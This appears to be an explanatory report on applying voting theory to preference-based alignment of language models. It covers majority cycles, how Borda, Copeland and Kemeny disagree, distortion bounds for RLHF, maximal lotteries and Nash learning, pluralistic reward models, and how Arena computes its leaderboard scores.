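| Sports, charts and other rankings | 6,000 | 15 options, 30 rankings | 14% |
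| Online polls | 22,309 | About 9 options, 33 voters | 26% |

The sizes are averages, and for the online polls they cover only those with a Condorcet winner.

Cycles are very rare in large elections. Barbaro and Kurella found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in the national surveys. If the respondents had ranked at random, about 700 sets would have had cycles. The researchers treated equal ratings as indifference and tested each result on 10,000 random resamples of its respondents. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had no Condorcet winner, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

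The figures for small groups are higher partly because of ties. In Boehmer and Schaar's collection, 8% of profiles had an option that tied at least one contest but lost none. In the remaining 6% without a Condorcet winner, every option lost to at least one other. Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles in the online polls, so 26% is an upper limit on how often a cycle left a poll without a winner. That figure does not include polls that had a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the other options.

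Cycles do occur in real elections, though. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, the narrowest majority in the cycle was 15 votes, so the cycle would have disappeared if eight voters in that majority had switched their preference between the two candidates.

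### How often the rules disagree

The three main rules also give different results for the Oakland election. Copeland gives a three-way tie. Kemeny reverses the 46-vote majority and puts Hutchinson first. If each candidate in a pair gets half a point when a voter ranks neither, Borda puts Resnick first, because Resnick's margins add up to 258 and Hutchinson's to 253.

Such three-way conflicts are rare, because Copeland and Kemeny both put a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. The two methods can therefore disagree about the winner in at most 14% of the profiles in Boehmer and Schaar's data. Borda differs from both more often. It missed the Condorcet winner in 12% of the profiles that had one, and in 23% of those built from Formula 1 results. In the national surveys, 6.6% of Borda winners were not Condorcet winners.

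In the national surveys, Borda chose someone other than the majority winner far more often than a cycle left no majority winner. If the same holds for model responses, choosing between Borda and a majority-based rule will matter more often than choosing how to break cycles.

Boehmer and Schaar compared the winners under Borda, Copeland, plurality and two elimination rules, and found that agreement between most pairs of rules was 27 to 48 percentage points lower when there was no Condorcet winner. They compared Kemeny only on full rankings, where its average correlation with Borda and with Copeland was above 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Plurality and the elimination rules agreed less with Kemeny, Borda and Copeland. The data mostly describe athletes, songs and places rather than people's opinions, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

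### The missing count for model responses

No one seems to have published a count of majority cycles in human rankings of language-model responses. Dong and colleagues used human comparisons of chatbot answers, but they measured how badly scores fitted the votes, and the number of prompts with a cycle can't be worked out from that. Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, has enough raters on many prompts, but the raters named only their favourites, which isn't enough to identify a cycle.

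The rankings OpenAI collected for CoVal are better suited to counting cycles, but with about 17 raters per prompt, chance alone could produce many of them. If those raters ranked four responses at random, about one prompt in six would have no Condorcet winner. The later validation study had far more raters per prompt but only 140 prompts. Even if none of those prompts had a cycle, the true rate could be as high as 2%.

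A convincing count of majority cycles would need the same people to rank at least three responses to each prompt. The responses should be ordinary samples from a model, not deliberately varied ones. If the population splits 55–45 on a pair of responses, a sample needs about 270 raters to match the population's majority 95% of the time. For a 60–40 split, about 65 are enough. If 1% of prompts produce cycles, a study of 1,000 prompts should find about ten, give or take three.

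Researchers who collect rankings from several raters should report cycles, missing Condorcet winners and ties separately, and resample the raters to see which cycles persist. They should also simulate panels of the same size using a noise model in which every ranking is a noisy version of one true order. Cycles would be evidence that the population itself has cyclic preferences only if they were more common than in the simulations. Researchers could also use the same rankings to measure how often Borda, Copeland and Kemeny choose different responses.

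## What is lost when raters give only an order?

Even complete rankings from thousands of raters, with no cycles, would not show how strongly anyone preferred one response to another. A rater who puts A above B might find A slightly clearer or might find B useless. The difference matters to a developer who wants the response that benefits people most on average.

### The same votes with different stakes

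In the eleven-rater example, seven raters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A. Suppose each response gives each rater a benefit (economists call it utility) between 0, for a useless response, and 1, for a perfect one. Two quite different groups could vote this way:

| | Benefit to the seven | Benefit to the four | Average for A | Average for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | A 1, B 0.9 | A 0, B 1 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
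| Second group | A 1, B 0 | A 0.9, B 1 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

B is the better choice for the first group and A for the second. Both groups vote 7–4 for A, so a rule that uses only the votes must pick the same option for both and will be wrong about one. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not help. Statisticians say that the average benefit is not identifiable, because different populations can produce the same data.

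Distortion measures how much a rule can lose in this way. It is the average benefit of the best response divided by that of the chosen one, in the worst case among all populations that fit the assumptions. Suppose everyone's favourite is worth 1 to them and the vote is 7–4 for A. If the developer picks A, the worst case is that the seven like B almost as much, while the four get nothing from A. B's average is then nearly 1 and A's is 7/11, a ratio of 1.57. If the developer picks B, the worst ratio is 2.75, so A is the safer choice. But if a favourite can be worth less than 1, the ratio has no limit. For example, if the seven get 0.001 from A and nothing from B, while the four get 1 from B and nothing from A, B is 571 times better on average.

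### Raters who sometimes choose the worse response

The raters above always vote for the response they prefer. Real choices vary, and the variation carries some information about strength if people are less consistent when they have little at stake. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this helps. They assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

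P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(η × (benefit of A − benefit of B))

The sharpness η is the same for everyone. At η = 4.6, a rater chooses a useless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. In the main case, each rater makes one comparison, and the number of raters is unlimited.

If the probability that a rater prefers one response to another rose in a straight line with the difference in benefit, we could calculate the average difference exactly from vote shares. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is impossible with any other curve, even for two responses. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens as it approaches certainty, so strong preferences have less influence than they should.

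Suppose η is 4.6 and 19% of raters get a benefit of 1 from A and nothing from B. The other 81% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The minority votes for A 99% of the time, and the majority votes for B 61% of the time. Each member of the minority has ten times as much at stake, but their vote is only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 11). The overall vote is a tie, although A's average benefit (0.19) is 2.3 times B's (0.081).

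Exchanging the labels A and B would give the same tied vote, with B now the better response. A developer with two responses could at least toss a coin. But suppose there are a hundred responses, one that the minority loves and 99 that the majority mildly likes. Every pair ties, and a random pick will almost certainly miss the best one. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

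(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. One method based on lotteries achieves this guarantee.

Reward-model training has a weaker guarantee. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it settles on the Borda winner, and its worst-case loss is somewhere between about η and the order of η². The formulas in the paper give these values:

| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing a useless response over a perfect one | Best possible guarantee | Worst case for reward-model training |
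| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | Between 1.5 and 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | Between 3.1 and 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | Between 8.0 and 25 |

The problem is worse when raters are more consistent, because someone who almost always votes for their favourite gives little sign of how much they prefer it.

### Why training can lose more than it has to

Part of the loss in the last column comes from missing information. The rest comes from Borda's dependence on which responses the developer compares. Adapting the construction that Gölz and colleagues use, suppose η is again 4.6 and three groups of raters get these benefits:

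| Share of raters | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 8% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 82% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average benefit | 0.137 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

X has the highest average and wins a majority against each of the other responses, with 53.5% against Z and 50.1% against Y. Z does slightly better than X against Y, with 50.3%. If 98% of the comparison responses are Y, that small advantage gives Z the highest Borda count, and training puts Z first even though it has a third of X's benefit. If the three responses appear equally often, X comes first.

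The example also shows that the worst cases require an unusual combination of near-ties, very uneven comparisons and a large majority that is almost indifferent between the options. The bounds don't measure how often real populations meet these conditions.

A ratio also depends on what counts as zero. In the example with 19% and 81% of raters, suppose every response gave everyone a benefit of at least one half, and the differences between responses were half as large. If η were also doubled, every rater would vote as before, but A's average would be 0.59 and B's 0.54, so the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1.

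Older versions of the theory, which assume that raters never vote against their own preference, led to stranger recommendations. Gölz and colleagues note that plurality then has the best guarantee of any rule that picks a single winner, while the loss under Borda, or any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, can be arbitrarily large. Few voting specialists would accept this as a reason to recommend plurality.

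The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the worst case for reward-model training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct examples in which the loss grows exponentially with η. Most comparisons in these examples involve a response that the starting model hardly ever produces. Training gets the relative scores of the other responses wrong, and the model can realistically choose only between those.

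*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the starting model and the model whose responses are compared. It studies a version of RLHF that limits how extreme a reward can be. With this version, the loss is only of order η if the compared responses come from the starting model, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer who collects comparisons of the model's own responses is therefore better protected against this loss than one who reuses comparisons of another model's responses.

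### A second question for each rater

A response can have a high average benefit and still give most people nothing, as A does for 81% of the raters above. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about inequality would choose the first. To make that choice, the developer has to know how widely benefits vary around the average.

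Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show what a few questions per rater can reveal. Their first result is that one comparison from each rater is enough to find the response with the highest average benefit. This seems to contradict *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), according to which nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. The difference lies in three extra assumptions:

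- A rater's benefit from a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features.
- The developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.
- Every rater's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more in total than anyone else.

The developer asks each rater about a randomly chosen combination, such as "longer but less formal". Averaged over all combinations, a rater's choices point in the direction of that rater's weights. Since all raters' weights have the same length, averaging over raters gives the population's average weights. Someone who cares little about one difference must care more about another, which the developer will learn by asking about other differences.

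One comparison per rater still cannot reveal the spread of preferences. Suppose half the raters in one population want long responses and half want short ones, while in another population half want formal responses and half want casual ones. Any single question splits both populations 50–50. Two questions per rater can tell the populations apart if one offers a long formal response or a short casual one, and the other offers a long casual response or a short formal one. Raters who care about length pick the long response both times or the short one both times, while raters who care about formality pick one long response and one short one.

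Ge and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of opinion. The developer has to record which answers came from the same person, which preference datasets often omit, and finer details of the distribution require more raters. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per rater, the limit of about η/2 still applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a response that loses every majority vote. To exceed that limit, the developer has to be willing to give such a response more than an equal share, because in their hardest cases the most beneficial response loses every majority vote.

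### Best-of-three questions

A developer could also show each rater three responses and ask for the best. Suppose A and A′ are near-copies, B is quite different, and every pair splits 50–50. If the same people like A and A′, about half the raters will choose B, and A and A′ will share the other half. If raters' feelings about the three responses were instead unrelated and equally variable, a third of the raters would choose each. The pairwise votes are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the near-copies appeal to the same people, but the three-way choices can.

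In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that how much raters like each response follows a joint normal distribution across the population, so a rater's liking for one response can be correlated with their liking for another. They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions produce the same pairwise vote shares. They also prove that the shares of best-of-three choices, for every set of three responses, determine the averages and correlations once the researchers fix an arbitrary zero and overall scale.

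A full ranking of three responses already shows which one the rater would pick as the best of the three. A developer who splits rankings into pairs and shuffles them, as OpenAI first did for InstructGPT, discards this information despite having paid for it.

### Strength ratings and response times

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response is more direct. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters could report a response's benefit as a number on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average benefit, even if the developer did not know who gave which number. Ge and colleagues consider such numbers hard for people to report, so they suggest asking only whether a preference is strong, which is easier and already part of many datasets. In their model, one such question per rater identifies the whole distribution of opinion if "strong" means the same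 size of difference to everyone and the developer controls how far apart the two responses are.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two ways the HelpSteer2-Preference project used strength ratings to train reward models. One requires a larger gap in scores when the preference is strong, and the other gives strong preferences more weight. In the eleven-rater example, suppose the four who prefer B to A call B much better, and the seven who prefer A call A slightly better. If a strong preference counts double, B leads 8–7. The Borda count weights the pair the same way, but it only estimates the strengths from the positions. If a strong preference counts one and a half times, A leads 7–6, so the result depends on a number the developer chooses.

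There is little evidence on whether such ratings are reliable. In the small study where people judged the same pairs twice, slight preferences were unstable, which suggests that the ratings at least help predict which preferences will last. For Llama 3, Meta dropped preference strength from its reward-model loss because the benefit had shrunk as its data grew, but it still used the ratings to choose which pairs to train on. Asking for a rating adds little work when the rater has already read both responses.

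Even a "no preference" option would help, because without one, a 50–50 vote could come from two groups with firm preferences or from people who don't care and pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement reflects lasting differences and when forced choices have created it.

Response times can indicate how strong a preference is without an extra question. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, a person accumulates evidence for each option until the balance reaches a boundary, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. For the tied vote between the keen 19% and the lukewarm 81%, the model predicts that votes for A take about 21% less time on average than votes for B, so response times show a difference that the vote counts don't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices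 and response times together can recover the population's average preference, even when raters differ and are anonymous.

The method assumes that all raters share the same boundary, so it could wrongly treat a cautious rater as indifferent. Reading two long responses may also take much longer than choosing between them, and the recorded time may include interruptions such as phone calls. Standard preference datasets don't record times, though according to the paper, doing so would take very little equipment.

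### Can one person's strength be compared with another's?

The main objection to all these methods is that strengths reported by different people may not be comparable. One rater may say "much better" about everything, while another says it only in extreme cases. Choices have the same problem. In the formula used by the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rater's choices depend only on the product of sharpness and the difference in benefit. A careful rater with a mild preference can therefore show the same pattern of choices as a careless rater with a strong one. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone has the same sharpness, and Ge and colleagues by assuming that everyone's weights have the same length. These assumptions make the mathematics work, but no set of comparisons can confirm them.

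The usual reply is that a developer who uses only rankings also makes trade-offs between people. Halpern and colleagues write that combining conflicting judgments into one reward settles such trade-offs implicitly and hides how. Majority rule between A and B maximises total benefit if every rater gains equally from getting the option they prefer. Borda maximises it if each step up a ranking is worth the same amount to every rater. Both assumptions are at least as hard to check as the assumption that two people mean the same thing by "much better".

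This is a good reply to a developer who wants to maximise average benefit and hopes to avoid comparing people by using rankings. It is less convincing to someone who thinks people should have an equal say however strongly they feel. Equal votes also limit exaggeration, because a rater who could add weight to a preference by calling it strong would have a reason to call every preference strong. A developer could give each rater the same number of "much better" marks, but that would assume everyone has the same amount at stake overall.

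## Does the result have to be a single ranking?

Most of the rules described so far put one response first, which disappoints every rater who wanted a different one. Because a language model samples its answers, a developer could instead use the votes to set the probability of each response.

### A lottery that nothing beats

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average by majority margin. To compare two distributions p and q, draw one response from each and note the majority margin of the first over the second. The average margin is

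Σ p(x) q(y) m(x, y),

where the sum runs over all responses x and y. If this is at least zero for every possible q, then p is a maximal lottery. Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s and Fishburn developed it in the 1980s, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues.

The definition also describes a game. Two players each secretly name a response, and the second pays the first the majority margin of the first player's response over the second's. When the majorities form a cycle, this is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. A player who always names the same response will lose to an opponent who notices, so the safe strategy is to choose at random, using the probabilities in the maximal lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and linear programming finds it quickly, whereas finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

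In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the eleven-rater example, B beats C by 7, C beats A by 1 and A beats B by 3, so A gets 7/11, B gets 1/11 and C gets 3/11. To check this, play each response against the mixture:

| Response | Margin against A (7/11 of draws) | Margin against B (1/11) | Margin against C (3/11) | Average margin |
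| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −7 | 0 | 0 |

No response beats the mixture on average, so no combination of responses can either.

B wins the Borda count but gets the smallest share of the lottery. Its Borda score is high because it beats C by 9–2, and the usual Borda count compares B with A and C equally often. The lottery draws A more than twice as often as C, and B loses to A. B still gets a share because C would, on average, beat a mixture of only A and C. That share is small because C beats A by only 1 and loses to B by 7. The lottery draws C 3/11 of the time, and A and B have equal Borda scores when C makes up that same share of the comparison responses.

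The probabilities don't work as scores for ranking the responses, because sorting by them gives A, C, B, which reverses the 9–2 vote and has the second-highest total Kendall tau distance of the six possible orders.

### What the lottery guarantees

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the lottery mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, it uses only responses from the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it, and it may leave out some of those.

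The lottery therefore gives a minority's favourite a chance of being chosen only if that favourite is part of an unresolved cycle at the top. When six raters rank the responses A, B, C and five rank them B, C, A, the lottery always returns A, the last choice of the five.

Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities in the lottery. If the model produces B twice, the two copies share B's 1/11. Adding copies that everyone considers slightly worse doesn't change the probabilities either. Three such versions of C moved A from first place to last under Kemeny, but they get no probability in the lottery because the original C does at least as well against every opponent.

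Other near-copies can change the lottery. Suppose the same six and five raters also see B′, the model's light edit of B, and most of them think it is an improvement. One of the six ranks it first. B′ now beats A by 6–5 and every other response by majority, so all the probability moves from A to B′. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies can affect the lottery however close they are to the original.

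Lotteries also avoid the conflict between reinforcement and electing a Condorcet winner. When two groups of raters merge, their margins add up, so a lottery that is unbeaten in both groups stays unbeaten in the merged group.

According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets the main conditions of Arrow's theorem once these are restated for lotteries. A rule can meet them because the result no longer has to be a ranking. The probabilities of A and B can still depend on C. If the developer deletes C from the eleven-rater example, A's probability rises from 64% to 100%.

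One changed vote can have the same effect. If one of the four raters who ranked the options B, C, A swaps C and A, A becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. A lottery's probabilities change gradually as long as the cycle remains, but they can jump when a cycle appears or disappears.

### Training a language model to play the game

A developer cannot list every possible response and solve a linear program for each prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes training the language model to play the game. The method, NLHF, has two stages.

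The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. The model doesn't score each response separately, so it can represent a cycle. With enough data, it can learn that 7/11 of raters prefer A to B, 9/11 prefer B to C and 6/11 prefer C to A. Its estimate for A against B also doesn't have to depend on how often C appears in the data, though with limited data it still might.

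The developer then looks for the language model whose responses do best against the strongest possible opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where π and π′ are two policies, meaning two ways of assigning probabilities to responses. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and show that it still holds when raters must choose between responses they like equally, provided they choose at random.

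Training uses self-play, in which the language model and an opponent each answer a prompt, and the preference model's comparison of the two answers determines the reward. The simplest opponent is a copy of the current model, but training may then cycle. If the model produces too much A, training shifts it towards C, then B, then A again. An average over all past versions would converge, but storing and running many language models takes a lot of memory and compute.

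Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current model and the starting model as the opponent. The blend's probability for each response is proportional to

(current probability)^(1−β) × (starting probability)^β,

where β sets how much the starting model counts. They also add a penalty for leaving the starting model, as in ordinary RLHF. The quantity that the first player maximises becomes

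P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, start) + τ × KL(π′, start),

where KL measures how far a policy has moved from the start and τ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty there is exactly one equilibrium. In the simplified case where the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, they prove that the latest version of the model approaches this equilibrium, so earlier versions can be thrown away.

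The penalty changes the lottery. If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, the eleven-rater equilibrium with τ = 0.01 is about 65% A, 11% B and 24% C, close to the maximal lottery. With τ = 0.1, it is about 52% A, 31% B and 17% C, so C replaces B as the least likely answer.

Later work tries to make training more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in simple self-play and proposes a modified version to correct it. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that an algorithm with no penalty reaches the original equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The eleven-rater cycle meets that condition, but a profile with a Condorcet winner does not.

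### Does it work better than a reward model?

The clearest tests use artificial votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. In one population, three of every five people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. Reward-model training made the model answer red, the Borda winner, almost every time. Self-play made it answer blue, the Condorcet winner. When the votes formed an evenly balanced cycle, self-play produced each colour about 33% of the time, while reward-model training settled arbitrarily on green.

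They tested independence by removing green from the first population, and self-play still chose blue. This was an easy test because blue was the Condorcet winner with or without green.

Results on ordinary prompts are harder to interpret. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation test, judged by a large language model, the best version of NLHF won 59.8% of comparisons against a reward-trained model. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and training only against the starting model won 14.8%, so the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with reward-model training does not show that NLHF is superior, partly because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference.

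Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) later reported a similar figure in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on prompts from HelpSteer2, and Nash-MD's responses beat those of a reward-trained model 60.7% of the time. The judge was a preference model fitted to HelpSteer2, so the result shows that Nash-MD did well on its own objective, which is weaker evidence than a preference among new human raters.

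*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests another method that aims for the same equilibrium. After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. These rates are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. Both gains are measured against the starting models, so they do not show how much came from the game rather than from further preference training of any kind. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares methods more directly. Its method, which also chooses which responses to compare, consistently beat the RLHF and NLHF methods tested when all used the same amount of computation.

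Even without cycles, there is a theoretical argument for NLHF, a lottery-based method, because it achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the guarantee still holds under the penalty if NLHF is compared only with policies that stay as close to the starting model as it does. The guarantee concerns average benefit in the worst case, so it doesn't protect any particular minority.

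### One model answers, another replies

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which the players take turns. A Leader commits to a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to produce one that raters would prefer. The Leader therefore looks for a response that does well even against the Follower's best reply.

In the eleven-rater cycle, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Five raters prefer the Leader's response if the Leader chooses A, four if it chooses B, and two if it chooses C. The Leader therefore always chooses A. Without penalties, the Leader is following the maximin rule, which picks the response whose worst pairwise result is best. The Leader has no reason to randomise, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying.

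The Follower is useful when people can ask for another answer. Suppose it offers C to users who reject A, then B to those who also reject C. The five who prefer A get it on the first attempt, the two who prefer C on the second, and the four who prefer B on the third. With three independent draws from the maximal lottery, each of those four would have only a 25% chance of seeing B.

This works because the majorities form a cycle. In the case with six raters against five, the Leader offers A and no reply beats it, so the Follower's best reply is also A, and the five raters would never see their favourite however many times they asked.

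In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the Follower's responses beat the reward-trained model's 65.6% of the time and Nash-MD's 59.4% of the time. The Leader alone matched Nash-MD, so the advantage came from generating a second response. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower scored higher than the Leader on AlpacaEval 2.0 (44.6% against 35.0%) but followed checkable instructions less reliably (61.9% against 71.7%).

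### Keeping several rankings

A developer can also preserve the raters' disagreement by training more than one reward model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted set of reward models that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that its split on each pair of options matches the raters' split. If 64% of raters prefer A to B, reward models with 64% of the weight should score A higher.

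For the eleven raters, three reward models are enough. One ranks the responses A > B > C and has weight 5/11, one ranks them B > C > A and has weight 4/11, and one ranks them C > A > B and has weight 2/11. No other mixture of rankings matches the votes in this example, but usually many do. If every pair splits evenly, the raters might be divided equally between two opposite rankings or among all six possible rankings. The reward models therefore need not correspond to real groups of people, and the method does not need to know who gave which label.

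Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. The number of models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the set's vote shares and the raters'. In experiments, the sets had lower error than the best possible single reward model. That baseline is weak because it treats a single model as predicting 100% or 0% on every pair. In the eleven-rater example, the ranking A, B, C would have an error of 0.15 by that measure, while the percentages implied by ordinary Bradley–Terry scores have an error of only 0.03.

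A calibrated set could include a reward model with extreme views. The same paper proves that a developer can remove models that disagree with the population far more than the best single model does, without losing much calibration. This helps most when raters largely agree. Among the eleven raters, even the best single ranking contradicts 36% of pairwise judgments. The theorem guarantees that outliers hold at most half the weight only if outliers are defined as models that disagree at least three times as often as the best one. Here, an outlier would have to contradict at least 108% of judgments, so no model could qualify.

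After training a language model for each reward model, the developer can show users several answers, combine the answers into one statement, or let users choose the model that suits them. The developer can also pick a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the eleven-rater example, this random choice gives the same probabilities as using a random rater's first choice. Xiao and colleagues argue for these probabilities as a goal in their own right. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, they want the model to produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, whereas a maximal lottery would always produce the first.

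Training one model per group makes more use of what the developer knows about raters. The groups may be demographic, or an algorithm may form them from people who vote alike. A minority with its own group gets its preferred answer every time, if the system can tell who belongs to it. But each group has its own minorities. Suppose the developer puts the five raters who favour A and the two who favour C in one group because all seven prefer A to B. That group's model chooses A, so the two who favour C lose again. Smaller groups would help, but each model would have less data to train on.

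Personalisation goes further and estimates a reward function for each user. Few users supply enough judgments for a separate model, so the usual approach describes everyone by the same few traits and estimates how much each trait matters to a given user. If the estimate is good, even a user whose preferences no one else shares gets what they want. But people who hear only what they already agree with may become more entrenched. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their sets small partly for this reason.

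The table shows how often each group of raters would get its first choice, assuming that personalisation works perfectly:

| Method | 5 who prefer A | 4 who prefer B | 2 who prefer C | All eleven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the Borda winner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| Always the Kemeny winner, or the Leader's choice | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Maximal lottery | 64% | 9% | 27% | 37% |
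| Random draw from the calibrated set | 45% | 36% | 18% | 37% |
| Personalisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Objections to drawing answers by lot

Pásztor and colleagues note that randomness is undesirable where consistency matters, and two users who ask the same question may reasonably expect the same advice. Random answers also satisfy fewer people when the majority is clear. If seven people prefer A and four prefer B, always answering A gives 64% of them what they want. Choosing A or B at random in proportion to the votes gives only 54% what they want on average, since the four gain less in total than the seven lose.

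One reply is that language models already draw their answers at random, so the choice is which probabilities to use. A developer could also draw once for each user and keep the result, so that no user sees the answer change. Maximal lotteries also mix answers only when no response beats every other by majority, which is rare in large elections. But if that is also rare for prompts, the lottery will usually return the majority's choice and will have little advantage over other rules that elect a Condorcet winner.

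Some situations require one default, such as the text of a notice that everyone will read. Taking the most probable response from the lottery is risky. If the groups of four and two in the running example swapped sizes, C would get 7/11 of the probability, although the Kemeny ranking would still be A, B, C and the Leader would still choose A. A developer who needs one response should use a rule designed to choose one. If the default is a whole ranking, the squared Kemeny rule can give a minority some influence without randomness.

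Randomness is most worrying when an answer could cause serious harm. If 1% of raters vote for a response containing dangerous instructions and the model gives each response in proportion to its votes, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting those instructions at least once. A maximal lottery would exclude a response with so little support, but it would always return a harmful response if a majority preferred that response to each alternative.

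A developer could first rule out unacceptable responses, then use a lottery or several reward models only for the rest. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues allow that raters may share a standard on safety, which would make a single reward model suitable there even if it is unsuitable for taste or politics. The developer still has to decide which responses to exclude. Raters may disagree about that too, and the same exclusions have to apply to everyone.

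## How are rankings combined when models are tested?

The same rules can rank language models instead of single responses. The rankings may then come from users, other language models acting as judges, or the individual tests in a benchmark.

### Scores from pairwise votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs the best-known public leaderboard. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

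To turn these votes into a list, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model that gives each language model one score across all prompts. In February 2026, Arena released the code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank. The published scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of X − score of Y)/400)).

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, gives the scores for 16–22 November. The last column applies the formula to them:

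| Place | Model | Score | Leader's predicted share of votes against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 | 52.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53.4% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 55.6% |

The leader should lose about 44% of its votes against the model in 22nd place.

A model can have a higher score than another even though most users prefer the other one head to head. Suppose users voted on three models in the same proportions as the raters in the eleven-rater example, with equal numbers of votes for each pair. B would score about 22 points higher than A, although 64% of users preferred A to B. Readers could not tell this from the list of scores, because scores cannot form a cycle.

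The scores also depend on how Arena collects votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in the resulting votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula so that the scores no longer include those advantages.

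### How easily the ranks move

In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points (±5, from 27,189 votes) and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 (±4, from 72,099 votes). If these margins are independent 95% intervals, there is only about a 73% chance that Claude Fable 5 was really ahead.

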